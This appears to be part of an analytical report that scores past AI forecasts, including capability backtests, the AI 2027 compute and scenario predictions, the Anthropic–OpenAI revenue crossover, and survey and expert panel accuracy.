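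So the forecast may have been close partly because two errors offset each other, with reasoning models improving faster than the old trend while faulty tests lowered their scores. One benchmark isn't enough to tell whether that happened. A fair check of the RE-Bench forecast would need agents with as little tuning as those METR used for the original scores.

### A cutoff just before reasoning models

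The backtest by Ho and colleagues covers reasoning models. They fitted a straight line to the frontier's capability at the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. The frontier ended up above the line.

They chose this cutoff because it made the test hard, and they describe it as maximally pessimistic. OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month, and every model that later raised the frontier in the test period was a reasoning model. The line was fitted only to data from before this change. With a cutoff six months later, the data would have included o1 and several of its early rivals.

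A rough calculation suggests the shortfall was large enough to matter, although Ho and colleagues call it slight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in June 2024, scored 1.81 on their scale, and GPT-5 scored 2.65 in August 2025. Before the 2024 break, the frontier had risen by 0.352 units a year. Extending a line from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at that pace gives 2.21 by GPT-5's release, which is 10.5 ECI points too low. Even at 0.55 units a year, the average for the whole period, the line reaches only 2.43, which is 5 points too low. A line fitted to many models need not pass through Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the actual miss could be smaller.

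Epoch's line for reasoning models had a much easier test in September 2026. The last record in its data was from June. Its projection of 169.9 for the end of the year implies about 165 for early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166. No comparable change of method had arrived since June, so this shows only that the line works while the trend holds.

Epoch AI's comparison of curves also covers the reasoning era and has more than one cutoff. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best, but a forecaster could fit the reasoning line only after several reasoning models had come out. Anyone forecasting in August 2024 would not have known that they needed a second line.

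### What makes a backtest look too good

Today's index contains information that nobody had at the cutoff. For example, a backtest that uses the September 2026 edition starts with GPT-5.2 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, although the edition with data to December 2025 had Gemini 3 Pro ahead. The later edition also removes some of the noise that made the original forecast difficult. Ruan and colleagues and Pimpale and colleagues partly avoided these problems by calculating general capability only from data available at each cutoff. Ho and colleagues describe cutting off the trend in September 2024, but do not describe re-estimating the index from the scores known then. The best remedy is to save every edition of the index and test each forecast using the edition available at its cutoff.

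The choice of benchmarks can also introduce information that a forecaster would not have had at the time. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a long backtest has to use the ones that lasted, which a forecaster could not have identified beforehand. In an additional test on newer benchmarks, Ruan and colleagues left out two on which no existing open model did noticeably better than a trivial score. This was reasonable for fitting a curve, but it removed the cases that Owen had found hardest. Models are selected in a similar way. Those that disappoint get fewer independent tests, so an index that requires four scores may never include them.

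A researcher who replaces one benchmark with another must also choose a scale for measuring the gaps between models. Costa compared six models with scores on both MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gaps were about the same size on both tests when measured in log-odds, but about 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro when measured in percentage points. A researcher who tries both scales and reports the one that predicts better has used the outcome to choose the method.

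Small samples can produce close fits by chance. Ho and colleagues found that FrontierMath scores alone explained 97% of the variation in METR's time horizons, while their whole index explained 85%. But they discounted FrontierMath's closer fit because it had only about ten models in common with METR's data. Relying on few sources can also mislead. METR supplied so many of the results in Costa's audit that, by a standard measure of concentration, the audit's 16 sources were equivalent to fewer than two of equal size. If METR's tasks favour some kind of model, dozens of METR results will repeat that bias.

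Training on test material can make a forecast of benchmark scores accurate without any gain in capability. If developers train on a benchmark's questions every year, its scores rise steadily, and a line through them predicts the next score well. OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems in training. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for such exposure. In a joint forecast, training on the tests also distorts the gaps between developers, because one that does it more heavily appears to have a lasting advantage.

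### Where each method has worked

The next table shows what each test supports. "Range" is how far the method had to extrapolate beyond its data, in several cases measured in compute or model size rather than time.

| Method | Target it predicted | Range | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone (Owen) | Average over many tasks, but not single tasks | 10 times the compute | No |
| Other benchmark scores (Ruan and colleagues) | Difficult tasks, for models that already exist | Up to about 450 times the compute | No |
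| Sloth (Maia Polo and colleagues) | Larger models in a family | From the smallest model upwards | No |
| Release date with an intermediate measure (Pimpale and colleagues) | Best score on a benchmark | Some test periods as short as two months; one rough check at 11 months | Only in the rough check |
| One straight line (Ho and colleagues) | Frontier of the index | One year from one cutoff; too low | Yes |
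| Separate lines (Epoch AI) | Frontier on most measures tested | Up to six months | Yes |

I would trust a trend line to predict frontier capabilities about six months ahead, and a year ahead only with an allowance for another break in the trend. For a single developer, the best-supported prediction is of how a larger model will perform when smaller models in its family are already out. This is of limited use for OpenAI or Anthropic, because they don't disclose the inputs that Sloth needs.

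None of these tests scores forecasts of the gap between named developers or of the probability that one of them leads. The joint model's estimate of 66% for a 2-point leader therefore rests on its assumptions about error sizes, not on a record of similar forecasts. Forecasters could start such a record now by registering each developer's expected score and chance of leading, along with the index edition and scoring dates. Doing this every quarter would give them eight sets of forecasts after two years, enough to show that a method is badly overconfident but probably not to show which of two reasonable methods is better.

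## How dated forecasts of compute, revenue and capability turned out

Forecasts published before the outcome avoid the hindsight that can make a forecasting method look too accurate in a backtest. The target dates of several forecasts from 2025 and early 2026 have now passed, though few concern a single developer.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027.

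Dean multiplied two growth rates. The first was chip efficiency, or computing power per unit of chip area. He expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to have six times the performance of the H100 and 2.4 times the area, a gain of 2.5 times in three years, or about 1.35 times a year. The second was the total area of chips produced. Dean expected output of advanced packaging and fast memory, the two scarcest inputs, to double each year, but divided this by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. That left about 1.65 times a year. Together the two rates give 2.2 times a year, and Dean used 2.25:

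10 million × 2.25^(9/12) ≈ 18 million H100e in December 2025

Epoch AI later estimated that chip makers had sold about 20 million chips by then, so Dean's forecast was 10% too low. Between 12 and 16 million chips were in operation, so the forecast was too high by that measure. Sales are the fairer comparison because Dean's total counts chips produced.

Dean made two larger errors that nearly cancelled out. He put the stock at the end of 2024 at 8.5 million H100e, 27% above the figure of about 6.7 million implied by Epoch's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025. He then projected that the stock would grow 2.1 times that year instead of 3. For the end of 2026 he projected 40 million, compared with 49 million in the sales projection given earlier.

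Dean also projected purchases by company. Adding those for 2025 to his figures for the end of 2024 gives the forecasts below for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Dean's forecast | Epoch's estimate | Forecast ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, chips sold | 18 million | 20 million | 0.9 |
| Google, chips owned | 4.0 million | 5.0 million | 0.8 |
| Meta, chips owned | 2.7 million | 2.3 million | 1.2 |
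| OpenAI, chips used | 1.6 million | 1.7 million | 0.9 |
| SpaceXAI, chips used | 1.5 million | 0.6 million | 2.4 |

The SpaceXAI forecast was by far the least accurate. Dean based it on the company's announcement that it would spend around $30 billion on AI servers in 2025. Chips awaiting installation may explain part of the gap, since Epoch counts only running chips for SpaceXAI.

The OpenAI figure comes from Dean's assumption that the leading company would have 9% of the world's stock between July 2025 and February 2026. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had 8.7% of all chips sold, but 11–15% of those running. Comparing Dean's 9% with the 11–15% range would wrongly suggest that he had underestimated OpenAI. The table gives Google's and Meta's total chips because Dean published no 2025 figure for their AI laboratories.

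Dean's forecast for the size of training runs was much less accurate. He expected the leading company to use 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP on a single model by February 2026, about eight times Epoch's largest estimate up to September 2025. The best guess in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though with extremely wide uncertainty. The error probably came from how Dean divided the company's compute. He assigned 40% to training runs, but estimates of OpenAI's spending in 2024 imply about 7% for final runs. That difference alone would make the forecast almost six times too high.

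### Capital spending one quarter ahead

In February 2026, Epoch projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter. By the measure that Bogaart and colleagues report, the companies spent $156.1 billion, so the projection was 0.6% too low.

This was an easy test, because the quarter was already half over and spending had been growing steadily. A forecaster who repeated the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have been 10% too low. The same trend projects $770 billion for 2026, which implies about $204 billion in the third quarter if growth is constant. The five largest cloud companies spent $230 billion that quarter. If the two counts cover the same companies, the trend's error grew from under 1% to about 11% within two quarters.

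### When Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's

In February 2026, Epoch AI forecast that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) would pass OpenAI's in August 2026, at about $43 billion. The 90% interval for the crossing ran from February 2026 to April 2027. Epoch AI based the forecast on exponential trends fitted to each company's annualised revenue, which was growing by a factor of 10 a year at Anthropic and 3.4 a year at OpenAI.

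Working back from that point, OpenAI's trend line stood at about twice Anthropic's at the start of the year. The time to the crossover is then

ln(2) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 0.64 years

or a little under eight months. Epoch AI called this an aggressive way to forecast revenue, because such fast growth often slows. There was already some evidence of a slowdown. A version that let Anthropic's growth change in July 2025 fitted the data better, by a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1, and put the crossover in December.

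Anthropic passed OpenAI earlier than either version predicted. In early April it announced annualised revenue of $30 billion, a week after OpenAI had reported $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Peers concluded in *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued* that Anthropic was now ahead. The crossover came four months before Epoch's central estimate but within its interval.

Measured by actual quarterly revenue, the change came in the second quarter. The OpenAI figures below are from The Information, as cited in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. The Anthropic figures are from its prospectus, as cited in *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). Anthropic's first-quarter figure is calculated from its nine-month total of $33.24 billion.

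| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.6 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price and treats the cloud company's share as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. Usage-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months. If all of those sales went through cloud companies that kept 30%, an invented figure, counting only Anthropic's share would lower its April rate to about $23 billion, just below OpenAI's. Its second-quarter revenue would still be $8.9 billion, well above OpenAI's $6.7 billion. The accounting difference could therefore shift the crossover by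 some weeks, but probably not out of the second quarter.

Epoch's simple trend also came fairly close on Anthropic's later revenue. It implies about $70 billion for the end of October, compared with the $81 billion reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The version with a slowdown fitted past data better but forecast worse, implying only about $51 billion. Anthropic's own expectations were lower still. It had projected growth of at most 4 times in 2026, but its revenue in the first nine months was more than 7 times that of all of 2025.

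OpenAI's annualised revenue fell short of its trend, which implies about $60 billion for late November. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* reports that it was around $50 billion by then, almost 20% below the company's internal target, which suggests that even a developer with full access to its own accounts can miss a revenue forecast by a wide margin.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 by estimating the actual pace of change relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means a quantity changed as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, the quantities that could be measured changed at about 65% of the predicted pace.

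The scenario's accuracy varied widely by subject. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score then was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than the scenario predicted for leading companies.

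The average depends on how one weights the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Weighting all 15 equally gives an average of 75%, and their median is 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred to average by category, because its uncertainty is mostly about what capabilities a given amount of compute will produce.

To turn the pace into a new date, one stretches the time since publication:

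new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) ÷ pace

The scenario's rapid acceleration begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027. By October 2026 the pace looked faster. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a later assessment of 70–90%. At 80%, the acceleration would begin around the middle of 2027, six months earlier than at 65%.

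The lowest grade in early 2026 was for how much AI speeds up AI research, at 17% of the predicted pace. According to a reply to a critic on Second Thoughts, this was mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speed-up that already existed in early 2025. By November the same quantity appeared to be ahead of schedule. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which they place five months ahead of the scenario.

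In August, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. But METR's estimate covers only one developer, and METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 times, so the result is too uncertain to count as a clear failure of the model.

Being on pace early in a scenario is also weak evidence that later predictions will hold, because the scenario's curves get steeper. At the end of 2025, the 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the scenario's model and 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error. The central trajectory then rises to about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours early that year, and doubling every four months would bring that to roughly 16 hours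 by December.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that AI 2027 overestimated task lengths more than 100-fold. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google, which show AI agents succeeding 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These data are a good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as forecasts of useful work. They are weaker evidence that the forecast was inaccurate because, as Naam acknowledges, the scenario's curve was for tasks like those in METR's benchmark.

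### Surveys and expert panels

People who expected rapid AI progress made fairly good forecasts of 2025 benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
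| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the forecasts missed by an average of 10 percentage points. The two largest errors were underestimates. Faulty tests probably explain only part of the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified, because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

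The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion, and threefold growth was at the top of the range many respondents used.

The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every question, but three questions about one developer provide almost no evidence about forecasting skill.

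The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions), mostly underestimated progress. According to Todd, a panel member, most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, was 23% at the end of 2026, well above the average forecast. The best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

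Todd attributes his early errors largely to uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. If other panellists did the same, the misses on different benchmarks have a common cause and are not independent evidence of poor judgement.

Scoring year-end forecasts in October also exaggerates how often people were too pessimistic, because a forecast of a quantity that only rises can prove too low before December but can't prove too high until then. Todd's own median of $225 billion for revenue at frontier developers may still prove too high, since OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $131 billion in the autumn, using the latest figures for each.

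### Whole-field and single-developer errors

Dean's forecast covers the world and four companies on the same date, so the errors can be compared directly. Its world total was 10% too low, and three of its four company forecasts were off by more than 15%. Errors in companies' shares can cancel out in the total, since chips that one buyer fails to get usually go to another.

The errors in Epoch's revenue trends also offset each other. Anthropic's later figure was $11 billion above its trend, and OpenAI's was about $10 billion below. Together, the trends implied about $131 billion, almost exactly the combined outcome. The match is partly luck. In August, *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the combined figure at $105 billion, while the trends implied only about $84 billion.

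But aggregating forecasts does not help when forecasters all make the same mistake. The survey's forecast of combined revenue was about half the actual figure, a larger error than AI 2027 made for OpenAI alone. Errors varied more by the quantity being forecast than by whether the forecast covered the whole field or one developer. Chip output and capital spending were easier to forecast because suppliers and buyers plan them well ahead. Revenue mostly exceeded forecasts, even the one in AI 2027, which predicted $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was around $65 billion.

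An older forecast, Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI would arrive, was also more accurate about computing inputs than about research progress. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true rate was 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve about 4 times at the first rate and 240 times at the second.

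Forecasts of the gap between developers are rarer. AI 2027 put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025. The later grading estimates that the top American companies were within two months of one another. Counting the revenue crossover, that makes two scored forecasts of relative position, which is far too few to show whether gaps are easier to predict than absolute levels.

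Prediction markets could add many more dated forecasts, since traders bet on which company will have the best model at the end of a month. A search found no published scoring of those prices at a fixed lead time, such as 90 days. The lead time matters because a price on the final day mostly reflects a ranking that is already public. A fair test would compare the 90-day prices with the rule that the current leader stays ahead, using the same leaderboard that settles the bets.
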